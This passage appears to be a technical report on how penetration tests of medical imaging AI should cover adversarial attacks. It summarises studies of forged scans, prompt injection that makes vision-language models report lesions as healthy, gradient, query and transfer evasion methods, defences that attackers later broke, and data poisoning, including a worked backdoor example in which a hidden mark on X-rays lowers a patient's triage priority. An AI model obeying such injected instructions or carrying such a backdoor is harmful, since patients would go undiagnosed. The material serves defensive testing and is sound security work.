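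The result also shows that an attacker who alters the anatomy in a scan may be able to harm a patient without the AI. If the attacker removes a cancer from the only copy of the scan, the patient is in danger even in a hospital that uses no AI. The model adds to the harm mainly when it acts before a person looks at the image, or when the attacker can alter only the model's copy. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made cancers into scans instead of generating them, a radiologist spotted all ten. Such crude forgeries could still work on a copy that nobody looks at.

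### Whether clinicians catch the error

A manufacturer might leave altered images out of the test because a clinician looks at every image anyway. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) examined both a model and clinicians. They trained the model to detect breast cancer on mammograms and used GANs to insert or remove cancerous tissue.

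The alterations changed the model's answer on 251 (69.1 per cent) of the 363 original test images it had classified correctly. Removing a cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and inserting one changed it on 209 of 319. Even on unaltered images, the model missed 30 of 74 cancers.

As with the CT scans, "fooled" could mislead here, because Zhou and colleagues' model apparently read the forged tissue much as its developers would have wanted. A common measure of a classifier is the chance that it gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model achieved 0.82 on the real images. On the fakes, it achieved 0.94 when the researchers counted the faked diagnosis as the right answer.

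Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and identified between 29 and 71 per cent of the fakes. Years of experience made no obvious difference. The researchers next showed the radiologists 100 real images beside their altered versions and tested them again on new images. Two improved significantly, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse.

The radiologists also often mistook real images for fakes. In an earlier session, they saw 100 real images without being told that all of them were real, and individual radiologists recognised between 53 and 92 per cent as real. A radiologist who doubts almost half of genuine mammograms is not a practical safeguard. The study did not collect diagnoses, so it cannot show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed.

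Two studies from 2026 suggest that recognising fakes remains hard, although the fakes in both were wholly synthetic images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Before they knew the experiment's purpose, only 41 per cent of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic X-rays with a mean accuracy of 75 per cent.

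The second study, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used only chest X-rays. Four radiologists judged real films alongside fakes from two general-purpose image generators. The radiologists caught 45.0 per cent of the fakes and wrongly suspected 7.6 per cent of the real films. When the generator had worked from a real, normal film of someone of the same sex and similar age, they caught only 34.0 per cent of the fakes. Of the four conditions, fake collapsed lungs were the easiest to spot, but the radiologists still missed more than half of those made from a normal film.

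These fakes added a collapsed lung, but the more worrying attack on the triage product would hide one. A hospital radiologist can also compare a suspicious film with the patient's earlier ones, and Zhou and colleagues expect this to expose many wholly synthetic images. The bigger change since 2019 is that an attacker needs less skill. Mirsky and colleagues had to assemble training data and train each of their networks for 26 hours, whereas Wang and colleagues sent a text description, and sometimes a film, to a commercial service. An attacker would still have to turn the resulting square picture into a convincing DICOM file and get it into the hospital.

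Small perturbations should be easier for clinicians to handle because the image still shows the patient's true condition. Zhou and colleagues also make this point, noting that a radiologist may notice when the model's answer does not match the image. Some recent evidence supports the claim that the image still shows the true condition. In a preprint, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays so that classifiers would misread them. The attack required full access to each classifier. On the scale above, one model that detected atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) fell from 0.79 to 0.39, and another fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

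A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of the altered images in the atelectasis task, and for 73.8 per cent in a task covering 15 diseases. The attack also changed the clinician's interpretation of roughly a quarter of the images in the broader task, so those cases do not isolate a weakness in the model. Pal and colleagues call the clinician's assessment initial and want to repeat it with several radiologists. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) also reports that invisible changes made a chest X-ray model misclassify images, but it bases "invisible" on visual inspection.

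The second half of the argument is largely untested. None of these experiments measured whether a clinician who sees a false AI result beside an accurate film would overrule it. A tired radiologist might trust the software or not look closely at a film it had labeled normal. A manufacturer that relies on clinician review to justify excluding an attack should therefore test that review with its own users.

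A film wrongly marked "routine" waits longer for review, even if the review itself is perfect. Customer hospitals' worklist records would show how long "routine" films wait, including at night and on weekends.

Some devices have no such check. In April 2018, the FDA announced that it had authorised the first computer-vision algorithm to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. If such a device receives an altered image, the patient may hear the result before anyone looks at the image.

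### Models that read text in an image as an instruction

The triage classifier has no instructions to override, but a vision-language model may follow instructions printed on a film. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such text could make a model miss a cancer.

The researchers took images of confirmed malignant lesions from 18 patients, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. In the attacks, they added an instruction to ignore the lesion, for instance by telling the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before it. Within images, they tried large high-contrast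 lettering, as well as faint and tiny lettering.

The study consisted of 594 attacks on four general-purpose models. The attack success rate in the table is roughly the increase in the share of lesions missed, so it excludes lesions the model would have missed without an attack.

| Model | Lesions missed without an injection | Lesions missed with an injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
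| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

An attack is more dangerous if staff cannot see the text. With GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny lettering was about as harmful as large lettering, but switching to faint lettering cut the miss rate from 58 to 33 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 69 to 14 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus probably could not read the faint text, because 14 per cent is lower than its miss rate without any attack.

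Clusmann and colleagues also tried two defences, separately and together. They instructed the models to behave ethically, and they had a second copy of the model check the first answer for malicious content. Neither defence worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

These rates do not apply directly to a medical device on sale in 2026, because the models date from 2024, were general-purpose products, and missed many lesions even without an attack. The rates also come from only eighteen images. But Clusmann and colleagues think the weakness is probably fundamental to such models, and do not expect it to be easy to fix. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) have since studied the question in surgery, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

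An attack is much easier here than on a classifier. To fool the triage model with subtle pixel changes, an attacker normally needs a copy of the model, a similar model to practise on, or many chances to query it. Clusmann and colleagues wrote a plain sentence and needed no access to the models' parameters. An attacker only has to get that sentence into the model's input.

Hospitals often receive patients' scans from external radiologists on a CD or DVD, or through a server with varying protection, according to Clusmann and colleagues. Whoever prepares the disc could print an instruction in the margin of an image. The researchers add that instructions could be hidden in metadata or in invisible text characters, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt on its way to an outside model provider. They identified these routes from knowledge of how hospitals work and tested the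 attacks in simulation, so their study does not show how often a planted instruction would survive a hospital's import software and reach the model.

A manufacturer can answer that question with a simple test. If it added a language model to the triage product to read the referring doctor's notes, a tester with a clinic's account could type an instruction into a referral and see whether the patient's priority changed.

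### Who would want to do it

For many attackers, money is a more plausible motive than harming a stranger. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that the American billing system creates a financial motive. Insurers pay according to diagnostic codes, and some doctors and hospitals choose the codes that pay most. The paper cites an estimate that medical fraud amounted to up to $272 billion in 2011. The researchers expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying. A dishonest clinic could then alter an image slightly so that the algorithm confirmed a more expensive diagnosis. A company running a drug trial might similarly influence an algorithm that measured patients' responses from images.

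This gives the attacker a reason to make subtle changes, which the stop-sign example lacked. If the clinic submitted another patient's image instead, the insurer could compare it with earlier images of the right patient, since X-rays and retinal photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. A small perturbation leaves those identifying features in place. In borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis, even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove that someone had tampered with the image.

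The fraudster in this account is a legitimate user who submits images as part of the job, so encryption and passwords do not stop that person, although a signature applied by the scanner might. The manufacturer of a device whose output determines payment should therefore assume a motivated attacker can reach the input.

The argument is weaker as evidence of harm to patients, because the direct victim is the insurer. It also depends on a prediction about how insurers will use algorithms. No one gets paid for a "routine" or "urgent" label on the triage worklist, but a referring clinic might want its own patients' films read first, and a falsely urgent film would push other patients down the list.

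The clinic's staff might not regard this as an attack. In response to warnings about dishonest physicians, Slee (2019) argued in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that adversarial examples closely resemble workarounds, which people use to correct a system's mistakes. A doctor who is convinced that the software has scored a sick patient too low may look for a way to raise the score. A threat model that lists only criminals would omit that doctor, who has access and a respectable motive.

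Mirsky and colleagues describe other motives for tampering with scans, few of which require an AI-enabled device. A patient could add a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan to support a disability claim. A criminal gang could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. Someone could give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis. These are reasons to protect the images whether or not a model reads them.

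Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the issue to a wider audience with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They suggested that regulators assess resilience to such attacks when they review devices that use machine learning. They based this recommendation on demonstrated weaknesses and plausible incentives, not on a record of actual attacks.

### The record of real attacks

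None of the studies above documents a confirmed attack on the model in a device in clinical use. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans of a dummy, and the attacks on models, including theirs, used research images or simulated prompts.

Broader statements about real incidents support this, but they are getting old. When the *Science* article appeared, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote in an announcement that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Apruzzese and colleagues' search of incident records and Elnawawy and colleagues' remark about glucose systems are more recent, but neither rules out a later attack.

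An attack might also look like an ordinary missed finding, and an investigator would have to compare the film with a signed original to discover the change. Where hospitals keep no such original, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. Still, without confirmed cases, nobody can justify including these attacks in a test by citing a history of injured patients.

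### The evidence for each input channel

The CT test shows that images traveling over a hospital network can be exposed to attackers. The most useful first test is to replace or visibly alter an image on its way to the model, because an attacker who can do this seldom needs anything subtler. If signatures or encryption block the attempt, the manufacturer has evidence for leaving attacks on that link out of the test's scope. If the attempt succeeds, the manufacturer has a serious finding before anyone computes a perturbation, and fixing the link will probably protect patients more than strengthening the model.

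Anyone who supplies a patient's image, such as a scan on a disc or a photograph uploaded from a phone, controls the file from the start and can alter it without breaking into a system. Testers should send altered files through the normal import route. They should give subtle changes more attention here than on the hospital network, especially if the output affects a payment or a benefit and a person may later inspect the image. There is less reason to expect an attack if the device only advises the patient who uploads the picture, although someone else may have prepared the file.

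The evidence that an attacker can reach the model's input is weaker for sensors, because the glucose study did not intercept a live link. A tester should therefore try to change a reading between the actual sensor and the model. The possible harm is easier to establish, particularly when a wrong prediction reaches an insulin pump before a clinician sees it. The manufacturer of such a device should have strong evidence that the link is secure before excluding false readings from the test.

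Free text is the easiest channel to attack, because referral notes, reports and messages are meant to be written by other people. If a language model reads this text, or images that may contain words, the penetration test should include prompt injection. The tester should plant an instruction using an ordinary sender's account and trace its effect through to what the clinician sees. A summary that omits a lesion could be dangerous if the doctor reads nothing else, but may do little harm if the doctor also reads the original report.

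## What a time-limited attempt to fool a model can show

A tester who can get a film to the triage model still has to find one that the model gets wrong and a radiologist gets right. A successful search produces a file that anyone can check, but after a failed search the manufacturer knows only that the attacks tried, at the strength used, did not work on the films tested.

### The search for a harmful change

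The tester starts with a film, x, that shows a collapsed lung and that the model correctly scores as urgent. Let f be the model, y the correct answer, and d the change to the film, with one number for each pixel. A loss function, L, measures how wrong the output is. For the triage model, it grows as the score falls towards 0. The tester then tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), where no pixel changes by more than e

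*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the average of this worst loss over many inputs as one measure of robustness. Another is the average size of the smallest change to each input that causes an error.

A tester can't try every d. A film scaled to 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values to adjust, and even if each could only rise, fall or stay the same, the number of combinations would have more than 31,000 digits. The tester needs something to guide the search, and the three usual methods use different information to guide it.

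In a gradient attack, the tester's computer works out for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the error. It moves all the pixels a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change larger than e, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe this method, projected gradient descent. With a limit on each pixel, one step is:

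new film = trim(current film + a × sign of the gradient of L)

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, changes the input in a single step. Carlini and colleagues warn testers not to rely on it alone, because its inventors never intended it as a strong test.

A query attack works without gradients. The tester submits slightly different versions of a film and uses the scores to estimate which changes help fool the model. If the product returns only "urgent" or "routine", the attack takes many more queries. The tester can start from an image already labelled "routine" and move it gradually towards the original film, keeping each change that leaves the label as "routine".

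In a transfer attack, the tester runs a gradient attack on a substitute model and sends the resulting film to the real product, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

| Attack | What the tester needs from the manufacturer | Whom it imitates in the triage product |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model file, the code that prepares the films, and a way to run both | Someone who has stolen the model |
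| Query, with scores | A test account that returns scores, and a record of any limit on requests | An intruder with an account on the cloud service |
| Query, labels only | An ordinary sender's account and sight of the resulting priority | A clerk at a referring clinic who can find out the priority |
| Transfer | A way to submit the finished film; details of the model's design and training data help | A sender who never sees a result |

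Carlini and colleagues recommend full access, because a model that resists an attacker who knows everything about it should also resist one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. Full access also saves time if the manufacturer supplies a working copy. They mention a review of published defences in which the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them. A tester with two weeks could easily spend most of that time rebuilding the model, so the manufacturer should provide a single command that takes a film and returns a score.

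With that access, an attack on an ordinary classifier will probably succeed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on models for five kinds of biomedical image, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 4 parts in 255. Accuracy fell to 0.04 per cent or less for every model not trained to resist attack. If the triage model has no such training, the manufacturer could have guessed that a gradient attack would succeed, so it learns little from the result. It learns more when the tester then repeats the attack with only the access that a clerk or an intruder has in the threat model.

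### Choosing the limit and getting the change through

A limit of 4 parts in 255 is convenient for researchers but has no clinical meaning. For the triage product, the limit should be the largest change at which radiologists still see the collapsed lung. The manufacturer can find it by showing radiologists a sample of altered films mixed with originals. If a radiologist will see the altered copy during normal work, the film must also not look altered. This condition does not apply on the link between the PACS and the gateway, where nobody views the films.

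A change of the same size can be easier to see on one kind of image than on another. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) found that a change of 1 per cent of the full brightness range was subtle but visible on chest X-rays and almost imperceptible on photographs of the retina. The lead researchers judged visibility by eye, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

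The attacker's change must also still be there when the image reaches the model. Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pixel values went straight into the network, but the triage product receives a DICOM file, which stores pixels as whole numbers, so rounding removes fractional changes. Compression may also discard fine detail. If the cloud service then averages a film 2,048 pixels wide down to 256, each block of 64 pixels becomes one, and a fine pattern of lighter and darker pixels cancels out.

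These steps are not a dependable defence, because the tester can include them in the attack, as Tramèr and colleagues describe. Where a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the tester runs it normally to get the score but calculates the gradient as if the step changed nothing. Where a step is random, the tester averages the gradient over many runs. The last check, which shows whether the attack fools the product as well as the model, is to save the film as DICOM, send it through the gateway and look at the worklist.

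### Why fuzz testing does not find these films

Every evasion test should include a control that Bortsova and colleagues ran. They shuffled the pixels of the change computed for each image, which kept the amount of alteration but destroyed its pattern. On chest X-rays, a one-step attack at the 1 per cent limit reduced the model's performance from 0.75 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the shuffled version left it at 0.75.

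A fuzz test that altered pixels at random would resemble the shuffled version. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. An attacker who follows the gradient instead of sampling at random may find one in seconds.

Failure also means something different in the two tests. Detecting a crash or mishandled input with a fuzzing tool requires no medical knowledge. The tool would not flag a doctored film that scored 0.08, because only someone who knows the diagnosis can tell that the score is wrong. An evasion test would never find the overlong department name that crashes the gateway. A manufacturer that has "fuzzed the model's input" has tested the software that opens the film, but very little of what the model does with it.

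### Attacks borrowed from a substitute model

The transfer attack needs neither the model file nor any queries. Bortsova and colleagues studied what makes it succeed, using 112,120 public chest X-rays and two standard network designs. They varied whether the substitute had the same design as the target, whether both models were first trained on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs), and whether both learned from the same patients. The figures below use the same scale and are averages over two attack methods.

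| Target and substitute | No attack | Attack, same design | Attack, different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both first trained on photographs | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Neither first trained on photographs | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Neither, and the substitute learned from other patients | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| As in the row above, with half as many films | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

A figure of 0.31 means that the target ranked healthy films above diseased ones more often than not. Pretraining both models on ImageNet photographs mattered even when their designs differed, probably because both kept some of what they had learned. The effect was even larger for retinal photographs, where the figure fell from 0.94 to 0.00 for transfer between models of the same design. On tissue slides, ImageNet pretraining did not improve the models' ordinary performance, and it weakened transfer in the main experiment.

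These are old network designs, and the researchers drew the "other patients" from the same collection, so a real attacker's films might differ more from the manufacturer's. The numbers have probably dated more than the practical lesson, which is that the tester should ask which public model and public films the developers started from, and build the substitute from those.

Bortsova and colleagues also advise manufacturers to disclose little about a model's design and to avoid standard components where performance allows. This is hard to reconcile with the advice of Carlini and colleagues, who accept a secret only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it with queries. A manufacturer cannot quickly replace the design of a trained model after a leak. Secrecy may slow an attacker down, but a test that depends on it will be out of date once a former employee reveals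 the design.

### What the history of broken defences implies

Testers may fail to get past a defence that the manufacturer has added. Many researchers have been in that position, and later attackers usually got past the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the early cases. In one study, researchers evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. In another, researchers found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference worked by obscuring the gradient, and they got past all seven. Such a defence makes it harder to find the change to the input that fools the model, but that change still exists.

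Those attackers used adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all, using attacks that were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried. They conclude that this work cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

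A standard attack tool can make a model look more robust than it is. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" twin. During training, developers steer altered images into the twin, and in use the software translates the twin back into the real class. AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks, only tries to move an image out of its true class. It therefore pushed images into the twin, which the software translated back into the correct class, and accuracy under attack was 58.61 per cent. The paper's own attack pushed images away from both classes at once, and accuracy fell to 29.52 per cent.

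The pattern extends to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve.

The people who broke these defences were leading specialists, and few penetration testers could match them in two weeks. A tester's failure is therefore even weaker evidence about what the best attacker could do. But most of a hospital's likely attackers are not leading specialists either, so a failed attempt by a competent tester is some evidence about what those attackers could do, provided they have no more access than the tester had.

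It also has to be a competent attempt. Carlini and colleagues list checks that reveal a badly run attack:

- Success should rise as e rises, and with a very large e the model should do no better than guessing.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference.
- Gradient attacks should beat query attacks. If they do not, the defence is probably obscuring the gradient.

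Without these checks, a reader cannot tell whether a report of "no successful evasion" reflects a strong model or a mistake in the tester's code.

### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the testers run one fixed attack on 300 films from 300 patients and every film stays "urgent". If the attack's true success rate on such films is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 per cent. When no attack succeeds in a large number of trials, n, the bound is approximately 3/n. The exact bound is higher for small samples, at about 10 per cent after 30 films and 26 per cent after ten.

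The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. One trial is one film with the whole attack run on it, so 300 attempts on a single film count as one trial. Ten films from each of 30 patients may count as far fewer than 300 trials, because films of the same chest tend to resemble each other. At worst they count as 30, and the bound is back at 10 per cent. The films must also represent the cases that matter. If the testers used only large, obvious collapsed lungs, they have learned little about the faint ones, which an attacker with a choice would presumably prefer.

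Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to delay one particular patient would nearly always fail, but one who alters 500 suitable films and does not care which patients are harmed could still expect up to five successes.

Testing more films would tighten the bound, but the bound still would not cover a better attack. With 10,000 images, the sampling error on a figure like the 58.61 per cent measured with AutoAttack would be only about one percentage point either way. The attack that Yu and colleagues designed changed that figure by 29 points. A confidence interval does not account for such a difference, because it applies only to the attack that the testers ran.

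Testers can reduce the problem by trying several attacks on each film and counting a success if any of them fools the model. If one attack works on 20 films in 100 and another works on a different 20, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 40 per cent of the films. Reporting either attack alone would put the rate at only 20 per cent.

### Keeping the false input medically plausible

When a device takes answers or measurements instead of images, a small change to the input may not be believable. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, tried to keep the altered inputs plausible with explicit rules. The attacks targeted a research system that asks up to eight questions, choosing each based on earlier answers, and predicts whether the person will die within four years. The system learned from a US health survey with 182,630 records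 and used 50 inputs, such as age, smoking and difficulty walking.

Liu wrote 247 medical rules. For example, a pregnant respondent must be female and between 15 and 50, and someone with chronic lung disease must have smoked or had exposure at work. When an attack produced answers that broke a rule, a program changed them to comply. The attacks had full access to the model and started from the answers of 1,000 people whom it had classified correctly.

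| Attack | Success at its lowest | Average over seven limits | Success at its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 18.36% | 33.06% | 57.35% |
| Projected gradient descent | 23.20% | 44.63% | 71.76% |
| AutoAttack | 36.52% | 64.70% | 91.09% |

The averages are hard to interpret. The limits ran from 0.1 to 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the largest would let an 18-year-old become 85. Liu concedes that staff would notice changes of that size. The results at the lowest limit are more relevant, because a person's age can then change by only about three years. But a yes-or-no answer is coded as −1 or 1, so shifting it by 0.1 produces a value no patient could enter. Liu's algorithms have no explicit step that turns such a value back into a real answer.

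The claim of plausibility is also weaker than it sounds. The reported 97.6 per cent means 41 of 42 combinations of attack and limit passed an initial check on permitted ranges, not that 97.6 per cent of the false records were believable. Some of the example rules concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 inputs. Liu did not test the attacks against other input checks a clinic might use.

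The idea is still sound, and testers could use it on a glucose monitor or the header of a DICOM file. They should submit only values that the real form or sensor can produce, and have a clinician review a sample without being told which records are false.

### What a useful result contains

The entries below are invented, but a finding this detailed would let a reviewer judge the risk and another tester repeat the work.

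| Item | Example for the triage product |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | A referring clinic's account; the sender sees "urgent" or "routine" but no score |
| Method and query budget | Transfer from a substitute trained on public films, then at most 20 queries per film |
| Size of change | No pixel moves by more than 1 per cent of the brightness range, measured in the saved DICOM file |
| Films | 300, one per patient, all "urgent" before alteration |
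| Success rate | 54 of 300, or 18 per cent (95 per cent interval 14 to 23) |
| Control | The same changes with the pixels shuffled altered the priority of 2 films |
| Clinical effect | Two radiologists still saw the collapsed lung on all 54 films; at this hospital, "routine" adds a median of 50 minutes' wait |
| Input checks | The gateway flagged none of the films; nobody noticed the repeated submissions |

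The query budget should reflect how many queries an attacker could send without being noticed. A researcher may send a model 10,000 queries overnight, but each query from a clinic is a film stored in the hospital's archive under a patient's name. Staff might mistake twenty near-identical films for a technical fault, but ten thousand would raise suspicion unless nobody was looking at them, and that lack of oversight would itself be a finding.

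### Remedies and what they cost

The best-established way to make the model itself harder to fool is adversarial training on altered films with their correct labels. Pal and colleagues retrained a classifier on their redrawn chest X-rays and kept the original labels, although the redrawing had changed a clinician's reading of some films. Training on such films with their original labels could teach the model mistakes, so the labels need care.

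Adversarial training may make the model less accurate on ordinary images, even when the labels are correct. In the experiments by Mouton and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 57 and 74 per cent, but ordinary accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five sets. On one set of tissue images, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.55 to 76.08 per cent.

They also tested a likely reason. They altered training images slightly so that a model misclassified them, then labelled each image with the false class. To a specialist, the images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new model trained only on these images still scored 81.62 per cent at detecting pneumonia in genuine chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50. It must have relied on faint patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help with diagnosis, but an attacker can easily reverse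 them. Adversarial training discourages the model from using them, so the model becomes harder to fool but loses some useful information.

The hardened models did, however, handle blur, noise and similar faults better on four of the five image sets, all except the chest X-rays. All the images were only 32 pixels square, far too coarse to show the thin line of a small lung collapse, so a manufacturer would have to measure the trade-off on its own X-rays.

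Making a model harder to fool does not always reduce its performance. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, reduced the success of one strong attack on a classification task from about 50 to 7 per cent with no loss of performance. But their model was used to find plastic cylinders in scans of a test object, which vary much less than patients do. The attack also has no fixed limit on the size of the change it makes to an image, and according to the checks of Carlini and colleagues, such an attack should eventually succeed on nearly every image. The starting rate of 50 per cent therefore suggests that the attack may not have been at full strength, in which case the 7 per cent is also too low.

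Protection also shrinks as the attacker's changes grow. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) includes a model trained to handle several sizes of change in small everyday photographs. The model scored 92.08 per cent on unaltered images, 66.69 per cent when pixels could change by 4 parts in 255, and 43.45 per cent at 8 parts. Training against one kind of change may not help with another, so a model hardened against faint pixel changes could still fail on a cropped or drawn-on film.

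Developers can instead try to detect or clean altered films before the model sees them. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out that these methods guarantee nothing when they miss a change. They also raise false alarms, so the test report should give the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate. If the gateway rejects 1 per cent of genuine films at a hospital that takes 1,000 a day, staff have to deal with ten wrongly rejected films daily. Developers can also prove robustness mathematically, but the proofs typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice, and only for the images that the developers checked.

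Besides controlling who can send films, the manufacturer can hide the score, limit repeated submissions and alert staff to near-identical films. Limiting submissions makes query attacks harder but doesn't stop a film that was developed on another model and works the first time. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, points out more generally that an attacker needs only one undefended route.

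Whichever remedy the manufacturer chooses, the retest takes more work than it does for a buffer overflow, where resending one file is enough. If the tester resends the 54 films from the example and all of them now come back as "urgent", the developers may have fixed the weakness or only trained the model on those 54 films. The tester has to build new attacks against the changed product, knowing what the developers changed, and the contract should set aside time for this work.

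## Whether a penetration test can cover data poisoning

A penetration test of the finished triage software provides very little evidence of whether someone has already poisoned its model. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) points out that a poisoning attacker needs access to the training data but not to the deployed system. The attack may have happened a year earlier, at a hospital that the tester never visits. Testers can better assess whether someone could poison the next version, provided that the scope includes the systems the manufacturer uses to collect data and train the model.

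### Why a poisoned model passes its accuracy tests

Suppose a data analyst at a customer hospital prepares the yearly export of films and reports. The analyst picks 50 films of collapsed lungs, adds a small bright mark to the corner of each, and changes the reports to "no abnormality". The manufacturer's software reads the reports and labels the films "routine".

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. The training set contains many collapsed lungs labelled "urgent" and 50 labelled "routine", and only those 50 carry the mark. If 50 examples are enough, the trained model fits both groups by raising the score for a collapsed lung unless the mark is present. Anyone who can put the mark on a film can then move that patient down the worklist.

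The validation study uses independent films without the mark, so the measured accuracy hardly changes. Even if one genuine film in 10,000 had a similar mark by chance, a study of 2,000 films would have only an 18 per cent chance of including one, and a single extra miss would not stand out.

### Where the poison can get in

Attackers may be able to poison a model through public datasets, because outsiders can edit some of the sources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset for language models. A public set of chest X-rays is harder to edit than Wikipedia, but a manufacturer that downloads one still has to trust whoever assembled and labelled it.

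An annotator at an outside firm can enter false labels using only the access the job provides. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, though there is less research on how feasible this is than on how feasible it is to edit web content. The triage product takes its labels from radiologists' reports, so anyone who can change a report before the export can falsify labels just as an annotator could.

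Pre-trained components depend on decisions made by people the manufacturer may never have met. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, clinical researchers often build on shared language models because training a large one takes so much computing. An attacker with write access to such a model may not need to poison any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers planted false biomedical facts in a language model by changing 1.1 per cent of its weights (its parameters), while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts.

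Hospital data returned for retraining is the obvious route into the triage product. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among the people who could use this route without exceeding their normal permissions.

In federated learning, each hospital keeps its films, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the changed parameters to a coordinator, who combines them. This protects patients' privacy, but the coordinator cannot look at a suspicious film. The FDA's draft suggests secure multi-party computation as a defense against forged data. This method lets several parties train a model together without revealing their data to one another, so it would also protect a hospital that contributed forged films.

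Some language models look up documents in a database before they answer. Unlike poisoned training data, malicious content in this database works without any training, and *How to make Medical AI Systems safer* (2025) warns that it can compromise the system. An ordinary penetration test can cover this attack. The tester adds a false document to a test copy of the database, asks a relevant question and reads the answer. For systems that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* treats instructions hidden in the retrieved text as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, and recommends checking the provenance of what the system retrieves.

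### How little poison is enough

In the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of settings.

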